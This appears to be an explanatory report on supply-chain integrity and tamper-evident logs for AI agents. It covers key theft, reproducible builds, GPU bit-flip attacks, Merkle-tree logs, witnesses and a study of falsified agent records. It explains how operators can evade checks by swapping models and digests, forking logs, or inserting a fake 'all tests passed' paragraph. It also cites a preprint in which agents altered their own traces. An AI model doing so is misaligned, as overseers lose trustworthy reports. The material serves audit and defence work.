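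The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel that investigated major security incidents, described the case in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The group had read the mail of 22 organisations and more than 500 people. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and meant to retire it in March 2021, but it still worked two years later. The US State Department discovered the intrusion using an alert it had written and a detailed mailbox log that Microsoft supplied at the time only to customers on a more expensive plan.

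The board concluded that Microsoft did not know how or when the group got the key. In September 2023 Microsoft suggested that the group had taken the key from a crash dump, a copy of a computer's memory saved when a program fails, but acknowledged that it no longer had logs showing the theft. In March 2024 it said it had not found any crash dump containing the key.

When a signing key is stolen, not knowing the date of the theft is as damaging as not having an explanation for it. If the developer knows the key was stolen on 1 June, users can still trust files that were provably signed in May. Without a date, they have to doubt everything signed with that key or find other evidence for each file. A public log of signatures shows when each one was made, but not which ones the thief made. To identify those, the developer has to compare the log with a record of its own releases that the thief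 could not have edited.

### Trusting trust and independent rebuilding

Thompson's compiler copied its own backdoor into every new compiler it built, so clean source code didn't prove that a compiler was safe. *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2005) offers a practical test for this kind of backdoor. The test requires the suspect compiler, *A*, its published source code, *S*, and an unrelated compiler, *T*.

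1. She compiles *S* with *T* and gets a new compiler, *C₁*.
2. She compiles *S* again, this time with *C₁*, and gets *C₂*.
3. She compares *C₂* with *A*, byte for byte.

*C₁* and *A* will contain different bytes because *T* translates programs in its own way. But both come from the same source, so they should behave the same way and produce identical output when they compile *S*. If *C₂* equals *A*, then *A* matches its source, unless *T* contains the same trap. To evade the test, an attacker would have to corrupt two unrelated compilers in compatible ways. The test works only if compiling the same source with the same compiler always gives the same bytes.

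Reproducible builds apply this idea to software in general. The publisher removes everything that makes two builds differ, such as timestamps and random file order, and outsiders rebuild the program on their own machines. If their digests match the published one, either nobody tampered with any of the builds or somebody tampered with all of them in the same way. SLSA therefore recommends independent rebuilders, who don't share the original build system or its cache.

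If the software in the cases above had been reproducible, rebuilding would have exposed most of the attacks.

| Case | Where the malicious code entered | Would a rebuild from the official source have differed? |
|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds | The build server | Yes |
| TanStack | A cache used by the release job | Yes |
| LiteLLM, October | A lookalike repository | Yes |
| Red Hat | Unreviewed changes in the official repositories | Only if the rebuilder left those changes out |

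IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* reports that the official source code for the malicious version of LiteLLM was clean, so a rebuild from that source would not have matched the malicious release. At Red Hat, the malware was in the repositories, so a rebuild from the exact source named in the provenance would have reproduced it. Rebuilding shows only that a program matches its source, so somebody still has to review the source.

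### Why model training is harder to repeat

An outsider can rebuild the serving code and the verifying program in this way, but usually can't rebuild the model. The rounding differences that change a model's answers from one machine to another also add up over a long training run and produce different weights. With deterministic software and a fixed type of chip, it is realistic to repeat a small model's training exactly. For a leading model, the outsider would also need the training data and as much computing power as the developer used.

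A signed training record is the usual substitute. Tan and colleagues propose binding the model's digest to a list of claims that includes the dataset digests, the training code version, the random seeds and a checksum of the training logs. They have not yet reported any experiments. Such a record makes it harder for the developer to change its account of the training later, but the account still comes from the developer.

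The outsider can instead repeat part of the training. The developer saves the model's state at many points and commits to each one. The outsider then picks a few stretches at random, repeats them, and accepts small numerical differences. AFTUNE, the system that recomputes blocks of a model's layers, checks fine-tuning in a similar way.

Checking a large training run by repeating parts of it still takes a lot of compute. Suppose a run has 1,000 stretches and an attacker interfered with ten of them. If a checker always recognises interference in the stretches she repeats, repeating ten at random gives her only about a 10% chance of finding any. For a 95% chance, she would have to repeat about 260 stretches, roughly a quarter of the training. Even then, she would miss interference small enough to pass as rounding error.

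Rebuilding therefore answers Thompson's argument well for ordinary software but poorly for models, so an auditor checking a model has to rely more on the developer's account of the training and on her own tests.

### Memory faults after loading

All of this concerns what happens before the model starts answering users. The weights can still change afterwards, because memory chips occasionally flip a bit, turning a stored 0 into a 1 or the reverse.

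A single flipped bit can greatly change a model's calculations. Models often store a weight in 16 bits, five of which hold the exponent, which sets the number's size. Flipping the highest exponent bit of the weight 0.5 turns it into 32,768, and that value then enters every calculation that uses the weight.

*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) showed that an attacker can deliberately cause such flips in a graphics card's memory. The attack uses Rowhammer, a weakness in which rapid, repeated access to one row of memory cells disturbs neighbouring rows. On an NVIDIA A6000, a single flip reduced an image model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%. The attack doesn't change the model's files, so the digest on disk still matches, and so does an attestation report made when the machine started.

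The attacker must run a program on the same graphics card as the victim, and the attack caused only eight bit flips on the A6000 and none on two other cards, including the data-centre A100. A model that suddenly gets nearly everything wrong is also easy to notice. Changing a model's behaviour in a subtle, chosen way would be much harder, and the paper does not demonstrate it.

NVIDIA advises customers to turn on error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra bits so that the memory can repair a single flipped bit. On the A6000, ECC slowed AI models by up to 10% and used about 6% of the memory. ECC also counts the errors it finds, so an unusual count can warn the operator. The operator could also hash the weights again in GPU memory while the model is running. Gan and Ghodsi's method of reading each layer in place would work for this, although they designed it for checks before use.

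### Making several people necessary

A hardware security module stores a signing key and signs data without releasing the key, so a thief cannot copy it. Using one would have made a theft like Storm-0558's much harder. It would not have stopped the attacks on SolarWinds or LiteLLM, because an attacker who controls a machine with permission to use the module can sign data with it.

Requiring several signers deals with part of this problem. Suppose a release needs signatures from any two of three engineers, and an attacker has a 1% chance of compromising each one. If those chances are independent, the attacker gets two or more signatures with probability

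3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

or about 0.03%, compared with 1% for a single signer. At LiteLLM the chances were not independent, since the owner's token led the attacker to the other two. Two approvals from accounts that one person can take over amount to one approval.

Separation of duties means that no single person controls every step of a sensitive task. LiteLLM's rule about the office device was a good example while it lasted, because remote access to GitHub was not enough to approve a release. However, an owner could switch off the protection on the release code, and the company could relax the rule for convenience. Users saw no sign of the change because releases carried the same signature before and after it. An auditor should therefore ask what the rules are, who can change them, and whether anyone outside the team is told about exceptions.

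### One administrator with three powers

Suppose one administrator at the company runs the storage that holds the model, edits the file that lists its expected digest, and maintains the program that checks the model against that digest. To replace the approved model with a cheaper one, she copies the new model into place, hashes it, and writes the new digest into the file. The program finds a match and reports a pass every day from then on.

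| What the company takes out of her control | What she can still do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Replace the model and the expected digest | The check passes |
| The expected digest | Replace the model, and alter the program to report a pass | The check passes |
| The verifying program | Replace the model and the expected digest | The check passes |
| The expected digest and the verifying program | Replace the model | The check fails |

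Taking away one of the administrator's powers does not help, because she can use another to hide the change. The company has to put both the expected digest and the verifying program under the control of people she does not manage and whose accounts she cannot reset. If the auditor signs the manifest in March and runs her own verifier in June, both are outside the company, and the administrator cannot make the cheaper model pass the check.

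She can still load the cheaper model on the servers while the verifier reads the approved one in storage, unless the verifier also checks those servers, for instance through attestation reports that cover the weights. If she also controls the logs, she can restore the approved model before June and delete the record of the swap. The LiteLLM attacker similarly deleted the records of the release jobs within minutes of the last images being released.

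## Tamper-evident logs

A tamper-evident log would let someone else find out if the administrator deleted the record of the swap, though it would not prevent the deletion. It supports the claim that nobody has changed the log, but it doesn't help if the event never reached the log or if the entry was false from the start.

### Hash chains

A hash chain ties each entry to all the earlier ones. When the logging program writes entry *i*, it computes

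*hᵢ* = *H*(*hᵢ₋₁* || *entryᵢ*)

and stores *hᵢ* beside the entry. The starting value, *h₀*, is usually a row of zeros. The newest digest is the log head, and it commits to every entry so far. Kao (2026), in *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows*, proves that anyone who finds two different sequences with the same final digest has also found a collision in the hash function.

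Suppose the company's agent writes four log entries, and an engineer later changes the address in entry 2 to hide a misdirected email. The digests below are invented and shortened.

| Entry | Stored digest | Digest recomputed after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read contract.pdf | 7a10… | 7a10… |
| 2. Emailed a summary to the wrong customer | c49e… | 15d2… |
| 3. Deleted the draft | 0b83… | e6f7… |
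| 4. Closed the task | 92fd… | 3ca8… |

A verifier who recomputes the chain gets a mismatch at entry 2 and at every later entry, because each digest goes into the calculation of the next. The first mismatch shows her where the edit is.

However, the hash function is public and needs no key. The engineer can copy the recomputed digests into the log, and the chain will then verify. The only sign of the edit is that the log head has changed from 92fd… to 3ca8…, and only someone who kept the old head can notice that. In measured boot, a security chip makes the same calculation and stores the result in a register that software cannot overwrite, but an operator can usually overwrite everything in its own log.

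*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) tested edits and deletions at ten positions in a log of 10,000 entries. A hash chain alone detected nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions. It missed only changes to the last entry, because no later entry could reveal them. The simulated attacker evidently did not recompute the later digests. If it had, the chain would have detected nothing.

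### Keys that change after every entry

In 1999 Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey made recomputing harder by adding a secret key that keeps changing. *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (Yağız, Horasan and Yurttakal, 2026) summarises the scheme.

1. The logging machine starts with a secret key, *K₁*. A trusted party keeps a copy elsewhere.
2. For entry *j*, the machine computes a message authentication code, *tⱼ* = MAC(*Kⱼ*, *entryⱼ*). This is a short check value that nobody can produce or check without the key.
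3. The machine derives the next key with a one-way function, *Kⱼ₊₁* = *G*(*Kⱼ*), and erases *Kⱼ*.

Suppose an intruder takes over the machine just after it has written entry 2. She finds *K₃* in memory, so she can forge entry 3 and everything after it. To alter entry 2 she would need *K₂*, and she can't run *G* backwards to get it. Cryptographers call this property forward integrity. It protects only entries written before the break-in, because afterwards the intruder has the same key as the legitimate program. She can still delete the last few genuine entries without being detected, unless someone knows how many there were.

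Checking is also slow, because the trusted party has to derive all the earlier keys to verify the millionth entry. The larger problem for an auditor is that the operator usually sets up the machine, and an operator that kept a copy of *K₁* can compute every later key and forge any entry. The scheme therefore only protects an honest operator against intruders.

### Merkle trees and their proofs

*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) makes a more pessimistic assumption, that the party keeping the log may be dishonest from the first entry. Outsiders must then check the log often, but with a hash chain, confirming that one entry belongs under a given head requires the hashes of all the entries in between. For a log of 80 million events, that means about 40 million hashes on average, or 800 MB.

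The two researchers instead put the entries into a Merkle tree, the structure that Gan and Ghodsi use for hashing model weights. A tree over eight entries looks like this:

```
                    h₁₋₈
         ┌───────────┴───────────┐
        h₁₋₄                    h₅₋₈
   ┌─────┴─────┐           ┌─────┴─────┐
  h₁₋₂        h₃₋₄        h₅₋₆        h₇₋₈
┌──┴──┐     ┌──┴──┐     ┌──┴──┐     ┌──┴──┐
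h₁    h₂    h₃    h₄    h₅    h₆    h₇    h₈
```

In the bottom row, *h₃* is the digest of entry 3. Above it, *h₃₋₄* = *H*(*h₃* || *h₄*), and so on up to *h₁₋₈*, the log head.

An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the log. Suppose the auditor holds the head, and the operator gives her entry 3. As proof it sends three hashes, *h₄*, *h₁₋₂* and *h₅₋₈*. She hashes the entry to get *h₃* and then computes:

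1. *h₃₋₄* = *H*(*h₃* || *h₄*)
2. *h₁₋₄* = *H*(*h₁₋₂* || *h₃₋₄*)
3. *h₁₋₈* = *H*(*h₁₋₄* || *h₅₋₈*)

If the result equals the log head she holds, entry 3 is in the log at that position, word for word. She can check this without seeing any other entry.

A consistency proof shows that a newer log contains everything in an older one, unchanged and in the same order. Suppose the auditor saved a head when the log had six entries, and it now has eight. The old head was *H*(*h₁₋₄* || *h₅₋₆*). The operator sends her *h₁₋₄*, *h₅₋₆* and *h₇₋₈*, and she makes two calculations:

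1. *H*(*h₁₋₄* || *h₅₋₆*), which should equal the old head
2. *H*(*h₁₋₄* || *H*(*h₅₋₆* || *h₇₋₈*)), which should equal the new head

Both calculations use the same *h₁₋₄* and *h₅₋₆*, so if both results match, the first six entries are identical in the two logs. If the operator changed entry 2 in the meantime, the tree now has a different *h₁₋₄*, and the operator cannot find a set of hashes that matches both heads.

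Inclusion proofs stay small because doubling the log adds only one hash to each. A billion entries is a little less than 2³⁰, so a proof needs about 30 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 960 bytes. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) measured 14 hashes, or 448 bytes, for a log of 10,000 entries. Crosby and Wallach report proofs of about 3 KB for their log of 80 million events. These are larger than this calculation suggests, partly because each one also includes a path to the newest entry.

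In 2009, their prototype logged 1,750 events a second on one processor core, or 10,500 if other hardware made the signatures. A small proof can still be slow to produce if the software is inefficient. Zhang's prototype takes 19 milliseconds with 10,000 entries because it loads every hash in the tree, though it needs only 14.

### What the operator can still do alone

None of this mathematics constrains an operator that holds the log and every copy of its heads.

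| Deception | What the operator does | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation | Deletes the latest entries and presents an earlier, genuine head | An outsider's copy of a later head or entry count |
| Rewriting | Changes an entry and recomputes everything that depends on it | An outsider's copy of any head that covered the original entry |
| Forking | Keeps two versions of the log and shows them to different people | A comparison of those people's heads |

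Forking is the hardest kind of tampering to notice because both versions of the log are valid. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' tests, the hash chain and the Merkle trees detected no forks. Only the configuration that published its heads detected any, and it detected all ten.

An operator that forks its log must also keep the fork hidden indefinitely. Tomescu, Bhupatiraju and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency Logs via Append-Only Authenticated Dictionaries*, explain that once two users have received different versions, their heads never agree again. The users can therefore still detect the fork by comparing heads months later. If the operator signed both heads, they can also prove to others that it issued them.

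### Witnesses, timestamps and public anchors

A witness is a party outside the operator's control that stores or countersigns log heads. Each time the operator presents a new head, the witness asks for a consistency proof from the last head it accepted, and countersigns only if the proof is valid. The witness needs only a few dozen bytes per head and never has to see the entries. One draft format for agents' logs, submitted by its developers to the internet's standards body, the IETF, explicitly treats the service keeping the log as untrusted. Under this format, witnesses publish their countersignatures where that service cannot remove them.

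A witness prevents forks only if users reject heads that it hasn't countersigned. The witness could also collude with the operator, which is a reason to have several. Crosby and Wallach's design requires at least one honest auditor, and anyone who submits an event must immediately send the resulting head to auditors. Not every auditor has to check everything, but if the operator knows in advance that nobody will check a certain head, it can tamper undetected with the entries that only that head protects.

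A timestamping authority signs a digest together with the current time. This makes backdating harder, since an operator that fabricates May's log in June cannot get a May timestamp for it. However, the authority normally stamps any digest it receives without comparing it with earlier ones, so the operator could get timestamps for both versions of a forked log.

Anchoring means publishing heads where everyone can read them and nobody can alter them unnoticed. Crosby and Wallach suggest a newspaper. If Tuesday's published head covers an entry but Monday's doesn't, the operator added the entry between the two, though the event it describes could be older. Bindschaedler and colleagues use a public blockchain, a shared record that many computers maintain together. An operator could anchor a second version of its log there under another name, so users need to know beforehand which identity to look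 for. The blockchain also holds only the heads, so it can't be used to recover a lost log.

The paper compares the trust that each method requires but does not test the alternatives. An ordinary witness or timestamping authority may be cheaper and simpler when the parties can agree on one beforehand. A blockchain is worth using mainly when they can't, for example when two companies' agents have worked together and the companies end up in a dispute.

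With all these methods, the operator can rewrite recent entries in the gap between one head and the next. With an anchor after every 100 events and one event a second, the gap is 100 seconds. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that anchoring 100,000 events this way would cost $2.30 on a cheaper network built on the Ethereum blockchain, and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. Anchoring after every ten events would shorten the gap to ten seconds and raise the cost on the cheaper network to $22.95. An operator can also widen the gap by publishing late, so someone has to watch for delays.

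The auditor and the company could have agreed in March on a witness, possibly the auditor herself. One head from March would protect only the entries up to that day, so the company would have to send the witness new heads regularly to cover the months until June. Each head and its entry count take about 40 bytes, so three months of hourly heads would total less than 100 KB. If nobody outside the company kept any heads, the log the auditor receives in June may pass verification even if the company wrote all of it the day before.

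### Certificate Transparency

Certificate Transparency has used Merkle-tree logs on the public internet since 2013. A secure website presents browsers with a certificate, in which a company called a certificate authority vouches for the site's public key. If a careless or hacked authority issues an attacker a certificate for someone else's site, the attacker can impersonate that site. Certificate Transparency gets certificates into public logs, where the site's owner can find wrongly issued ones, but it doesn't stop authorities from issuing them.

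1. The authority submits each new certificate to several logs, which different organisations run.
2. Each log returns a signed promise to include the certificate within a fixed time, typically a day.
3. The log adds the certificate to its Merkle tree and publishes a signed head.
4. The browser checks the promises that come with the certificate. The major browsers reject new certificates without them.
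5. Independent monitors fetch the new heads, check that they are consistent with the old ones, and search the new certificates for suspicious names.

If a certificate is missing from the log after the deadline, a site owner who holds the signed promise to include it can prove that the log's operator broke that promise. An AI company could give its customers similar promises about entries in its own log.

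Tomescu and colleagues point out that a site owner can't efficiently look up just her own certificates, so she has to download every certificate in the log. They estimate that if 30 million owners did this, a log server would need to send 99.5 gigabytes a second. Someone who wants every entry about herself in an AI company's log would have the same difficulty.

Crosby and Wallach propose a remedy called Merkle aggregation. Each entry carries labels, such as a customer's number, and every node in the tree carries the combined labels of the entries below it. The hashes cover the labels too. When a customer asks for her entries, the operator can skip the branches without her label and still prove that it has left out none of her labeled entries. This works only if the entries were labeled correctly, and the operator has to choose the kinds of label when it creates the log.

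In 2021 a single flipped bit forced Yeti 2022, one of the certificate authority DigiCert's logs, out of service. The flip, probably a hardware fault, corrupted the stored hash of one certificate among tens of millions, and the log then signed a head computed from the wrong hash. Outsiders who recomputed the head from the certificates got a different result.

DigiCert could not repair the log. To match the signed head, it would have had to find a certificate whose hash was the corrupted value, which is infeasible. Signing a corrected head would have created two conflicting heads for the same entries, which is what a dishonest log would produce. DigiCert closed the log to new certificates. The effect on websites was small because browsers require promises from more than one log.

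A log can fail verification by accident, so a failure doesn't prove that anyone cheated. The auditor should find out which entry fails and how its stored hash differs from the correct one. Editing an entry would change about half the bits of its hash, so a difference of only one bit points to an accident. An operator can prevent most such accidents by having a second machine recompute each head from the stored entries before anyone signs it.

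### Recent designs for AI systems

Several projects applied these methods to AI systems in 2026. They use mostly the same cryptography and differ more in the resources they need and which parties they still rely on to be honest.

**Agent Flight Recorder** records each tool call an agent makes. Each entry contains the action the model proposed, the safety rules that ran, any human approval, the command as executed and its effects. It also identifies the documents and code involved and any other agent that requested the action. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave out the model's reasoning, partly because providers may forbid customers to log it. The program chains the entries, builds a Merkle tree over every 100 entries, and anchors the result on a blockchain.

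The paper describes the cost as an additional 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, but its results show that these are totals. Plain logging took 20 microseconds and 272 bytes, so the increase is about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes. Roughly one event in a hundred takes much longer, about 30 milliseconds, because the program has to sign a blockchain transaction. Most of the tests used synthetic events. The design assumes the machine that records the events can be trusted until someone breaks into it, and relies on the blockchain to keep the heads available.

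**PunkGo**, the system in *Right to History*, is for people who run agents on their own computers. Every action must go through one small program, which checks that the agent has permission and adds an entry to a Merkle tree. This took 0.7 to 1.3 milliseconds per action, and the program handled about 400 actions a second, enough for one person's agents. Zhang trusts this program and the hardware but not the agents. Anyone with administrator rights can stop the program, edit the database and rebuild the tree. PunkGo can export signed tree heads for a witness to keep, but it does not yet have a witness.

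**RuntimeGuard-AI** addresses when a log entry counts as written. When a program saves a file, the operating system usually holds the data in memory for a while before writing it to disk. If the machine loses power in between, the entry disappears, even though the agent may already have taken the action it records, such as sending an email. A dishonest operator could also blame a missing entry on a power loss.

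*The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) describes a program that gives the caller a signed receipt for each decision, stating whether the log entry had reached the disk. Someone who keeps a receipt can later demand that the operator produce the matching entry.

| When the program replies | Median delay | Requests per second |
|---|---|---|
| After deciding, with no log entry | 0.9 microseconds | 1.7 million |
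| After handing the entry to the operating system | 142 microseconds | 27,193 |
| After the disk confirms the entry | 16 milliseconds | about 242 |

These figures are for four requests at a time. Much of the 16-millisecond delay is queueing, because the program writes entries to disk one by one to keep them in order. With one request at a time, the delay was about 4 milliseconds. Even 16 milliseconds hardly matters for an agent that waits seconds for its model to answer, but a limit of 242 entries a second would be a serious problem for a busy gateway. The gateway's operator could save many entries in one step, as databases often do, though Beshane measured only entries saved individually.

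RuntimeGuard-AI depends on the integrity of the running program, the disk and the signing keys. An administrator who replaced all three could replace the history. Whoever holds the signing keys could also fork the log unnoticed, unless users compare log heads or rely on an outside witness. Beshane does not try to defend against a rollback to an older, valid copy of the log.

**halo-record** is an open-source package by Brian Kuan that an AI vendor can add to its agent. It writes a hash chain that anyone can verify without a key. PyPI's *halo-record* page calls this "the audit trail the vendor runs but cannot edit", which is true only if an outside witness holds the chain's heads. Otherwise, as the page acknowledges, the vendor can delete the records of a bad day and reseal the chain. Help Net Security's *Halo-record* adds that a witness run by the vendor proves nothing to its customers. The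 argument for an outside witness is correct, though Kuan has an interest in it because he plans to fund the project by selling a witness service.

A witness that holds a count and a head can show that the vendor deleted an entry after it was counted, but not that the vendor failed to write one. The page therefore overstates what a witness can do when it presents one as the way to prove completeness. There are no published speed measurements for halo-record to compare with the others.

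| Design | Reported cost | What an auditor still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Flight Recorder | 48 microseconds per event, plus $2.30 per 100,000 events | The recording machine until a break-in, and the blockchain |
| PunkGo | 0.7 to 1.3 milliseconds per action | The recording program, the hardware and anyone with administrator rights |
| RuntimeGuard-AI | 142 microseconds, or 16 milliseconds with the entry on disk | The program, the disk and the signing keys |
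| halo-record | No figures | The operator, unless an outside witness holds the heads |

The measured overheads suggest that hashing takes little time and that most of the delay comes from waiting for storage. They can't be used to rank the designs, because the projects used different computers and programming languages, and some may count an entry as written while it is still only in memory. An auditor choosing between these designs should care more about who holds the heads than about speed. Only Agent Flight Recorder routinely sends the heads outside the operator's control.

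### Permanent logs and the erasure of personal data

An agent that reads customers' documents and sends emails will record a lot of personal data in its log. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can in many circumstances require an organisation to erase data about them. If the operator deletes the text of an entry from a simple hash chain, nobody can recompute that entry's digest, so the operator seems unable to both comply with an erasure request and keep the whole log verifiable.

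One solution is to store personal data outside the log and record only its digest. Kao proposes entries consisting only of fixed-length digests, which also hides the size of each record. In a medical system, for instance, an unusually large record might reveal that a patient had a scan. When someone asks for erasure, the operator deletes the data but keeps the digest, so later checks of the log still pass.

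Beshane warns, however, that a plain digest doesn't keep guessable data confidential. There are only ten billion possible ten-digit phone numbers, for example, and a modern graphics card can hash them all within minutes and find the one that matches. The operator should instead log a commitment, *d* = *H*(*r* || data), where *r* is a long random number, and store *r* with the data. Once the operator has deleted both, nobody can test a guess against the logged commitment.

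Another way to erase data is to encrypt it and destroy the key when someone asks for erasure, which makes every copy unreadable at once, including backups. Zhang suggests a separate key for each person but has not built this. In Agent Flight Recorder, the program derives each entry's key from a key for the whole batch of 100. Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that deleting only an entry's key achieves nothing, because the operator can derive it again, so the batch key must be deleted too. But the program derives the batch key from a single master secret, and an operator who keeps that secret can recreate every key in the log. Independent random keys would avoid this, but the operator would have to store and protect a great many of them.

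Merkle aggregation can help with routine deletion. If every entry carries the date until which the operator must keep it, and every node carries the latest date among the entries below it, the operator can delete a whole branch once the date at its top has passed. The operator keeps the hash and date from the top of each deleted branch, which proves that nothing in the branch still had to be kept.

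Whether any of this satisfies the law is less certain. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that whether destroying the keys complies depends on the jurisdiction, how long the operator keeps the data, and whether what remains in the log can still be linked to a person. The time of an email and the name of the tool that sent it may be enough to identify someone. Zhang notes that a legal duty to keep logs could sometimes override a request for erasure.

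Erasure also deprives the auditor of evidence. If the operator has deleted the contents of an email, she can confirm that the log once had an entry for it but can't read it or see who received it. A dishonest operator could use privacy as an excuse to delete embarrassing records. The auditor should therefore ask the operator to log each erasure as a separate entry, with the date, reason and approver, and then compare those entries with the erasure requests customers say they made.

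## Who writes the record, and what it can leave out

The auditor can compare logged erasures with customers' requests because the customers know what they asked for. But most of what an AI agent does is recorded only in the log, which the harness usually writes. Hash chains and outside witnesses can show that the log hasn't been altered since it was written, but not that it is complete or that its entries were true when they were recorded.

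Sometimes the agent can also write to the record. In tests described in a 2026 preprint by Qin, Schmotz and others, agents that could write to their own traces altered them.

### A log that was false from the start

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested whether a hash chain makes a log trustworthy. They took aider, an open-source programming agent, added a hash chain to its log, and made it falsify the log as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply. In another 14 it added a paragraph the model had never written, claiming that all the tests had passed. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs.

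The chain worked as designed, since it covers only what the harness writes. A witness who had stored every log head would have found nothing wrong either.

The researchers also examined the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. They looked for a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it, and found none. Three frameworks keep a log that the harness only appends to, and one of these includes a checksum that it computes itself. The other thirteen keep no such log.

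A language model did most of this audit. It read each framework three times and had to quote the file and line behind each verdict. A model from another company agreed on fifteen of the sixteen verdicts and gave the remaining framework, aider, partial credit. People reviewed that disagreement and agreed with the first model, but only the models judged the other fifteen. The audit left out products without public source code, such as Claude Code, and four of the sixteen projects were nearly dormant. The result is convincing for open-source frameworks as published, but it doesn't show what a company might add when it deploys one.

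### Tool calls that disappeared without tampering

SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, produced incomplete records without anyone interfering. It accepts one tool call at a time. If the model sends several in one reply, or includes a disallowed argument, the harness rejects the reply and prompts the model again. It doesn't save the reply or the rejection.

Dai and colleagues ran SWE-agent 28 times with GPT-5.5, and 19 of the records lacked at least one tool call. The records left out 37 of the model's 412 calls. Of the missing calls, 21 were in replies with several calls, 14 had a forbidden argument, and the researchers could not explain the other two. How often calls go missing depends on how the model makes them. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, 13 of 28 records lacked calls.

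SWE-agent refused these calls, so they had no effect, and the record may still accurately list what the agent did. But a safety auditor also wants to know what the model tried to do. If a model asked to read one file and delete another in the same reply, the record would not show the attempted deletion.

The researchers examined 365 unaltered records from five harnesses and found 33 with gaps that would mislead a reader. SWE-agent produced 31 of these, and the other four harnesses produced two. A reader could not tell the 33 from complete records using the records alone.

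### What readers notice

A careful reader might still spot a false record by its inconsistencies. To test this, Dai and colleagues had five harnesses work on fourteen programming tasks, for up to seven minutes each. They gave the records to three language models and a panel of people, and asked them to identify what had gone wrong in the code and whether anyone had altered the record.

For the question about alterations, the researchers made 115 altered copies, each with one item removed, changed or invented. They refined their method until a model shown both versions side by side could no longer reliably pick the altered one. The results therefore apply to careful tampering, and clumsy edits would be easier to notice.

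| Reader | Identified the fault in the code | Called altered records altered | Called clean records altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91% of runs | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% of runs | 85% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81% of runs | 49% | 20% |
| Human panel, by majority | 11 of 14 runs | 37% | 10% |

Gemini caught the most alterations, but mainly because it labeled records "altered" more often. Gemini and Claude each flagged altered records at a rate about 44 percentage points higher than intact ones. If one record in ten were altered, about half of Claude's warnings would be correct, compared with fewer than one in five of Gemini's.

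Missing replies were especially hard to detect. When the researchers asked Claude and DeepSeek directly whether aider's records were faithful, neither could really tell honest records from those with a missing reply. Claude doubted 5 of 13 honest records and 7 of 14 with a missing reply, while DeepSeek doubted 11 of 14 honest records and 8 of 14 with a missing reply. Claude did better with the invented paragraph, questioning it in all 14 records because they contained no output from the tests it mentioned. But when asked only what had happened in the run, Claude quoted that paragraph every time as the agent's own report.

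The models also overestimated their evidence. They had to quote the passages behind their answers and label whether anything besides the agent's own words supported each one. Claude labeled 87% of its quotations as supported, but 69% were. The corresponding figures were 96% and 41% for Gemini, and 94% and 48% for DeepSeek. This standard is generous because it counts tool output that the harness had saved. Only 16% to 22% of the quotations came from material that the harness had not written.

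A company that uses a model to review its agents' logs may get good explanations of the failures the logs describe, but it should not take a clean review as evidence that the logs are complete.

### A second writer

As a remedy, Dai and colleagues propose having a separate component write a second record of the same run. This component records the harness's calls to the model and its actions on files and programs, since any harness must do both.

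1. On the model side, every request and reply passes through a proxy, a relay program that keeps a copy.
2. On the environment side, a monitor lists every program that starts and every file that changes.
3. Both write to a log outside the harness, which the researchers call the ledger. It has its own hash chain, and a public service timestamps its head.
4. After the run, a program splits the harness's record into items, such as a piece of the model's text, the arguments of a tool call or the output of a tool.
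5. It compares these items with the ledger in both directions.

If *L* is the set of items in the ledger and *R* is the set in the harness's record, then *L* ∖ *R* contains the items omitted from the record. *R* ∖ *L* contains the items in the record that are missing from the ledger, which were either fabricated or rewritten.

| Ledger | Harness's record | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Model asks to run the tests | Model asks to run the tests | Match |
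| Test output: 1 failed | Test output: 1 passed | Rewritten |
| Model asks to delete a file | | Omitted |
| | Model reports that all tests pass | Fabricated |

A harness also writes some text itself, such as a note that a command did not run. The comparison needs exemptions for this text, or it would flag accurate records as false. The researchers define exemptions by an item's place in the record, never by its wording, because a harness could otherwise hide a false entry by including an exempt phrase.

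The system's core is about 230 lines of code, and the proxy adds about a millisecond to each model call. The ledger needs only slightly more space than the records it checks, but the prototype stores 2.78 times as much because two of the harnesses rewrite their whole file at every step.

Giving a model the ledger did not make it better at explaining faults. The researchers did not test whether the ledger helps models find alterations, so it still might. Their own comparison is mechanical and does not depend on a reader noticing the alterations.

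### How many alterations the comparison found

The most informative test used 84 runs of three harnesses with GPT-5.5. Dai and colleagues fixed every rule and exemption before any of these records existed. The comparison detected 64 of 66 alterations, including all 19 fabrications, 16 of 17 rewritten items and 29 of 30 omissions. It reported no invented or rewritten items in the 84 clean records. It reported omissions in 15 of them, all SWE-agent records that really lacked tool calls.

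A check that is too lenient would also raise no false alarms. The researchers ruled this out by comparing 199 clean records with ledgers from runs of other tasks, and the program reported a mismatch in every one.

| Test | Alterations found | Clean records wrongly reported |
|---|---|---|
| Aider's false logs | 28 of 28 | 0 of 28 |
| DeepSeek runs, five harnesses | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115, or 37 of 115 with only the exemptions named beforehand |
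| GPT-5.5 runs, three harnesses, rules fixed first | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| GPT-5.5 runs, two more harnesses, same rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

In the DeepSeek test, the detection rate is more reliable than the false-alarm rate because the researchers wrote part of the exemption list after reading the test records. Most of the 37 false alarms occurred because the harness saves the last tool output when a run ends but never sends it back to the model, so the proxy has no copy. Exempting these outputs is reasonable, but the records that prompted the exemption cannot also be used to measure how well it works.

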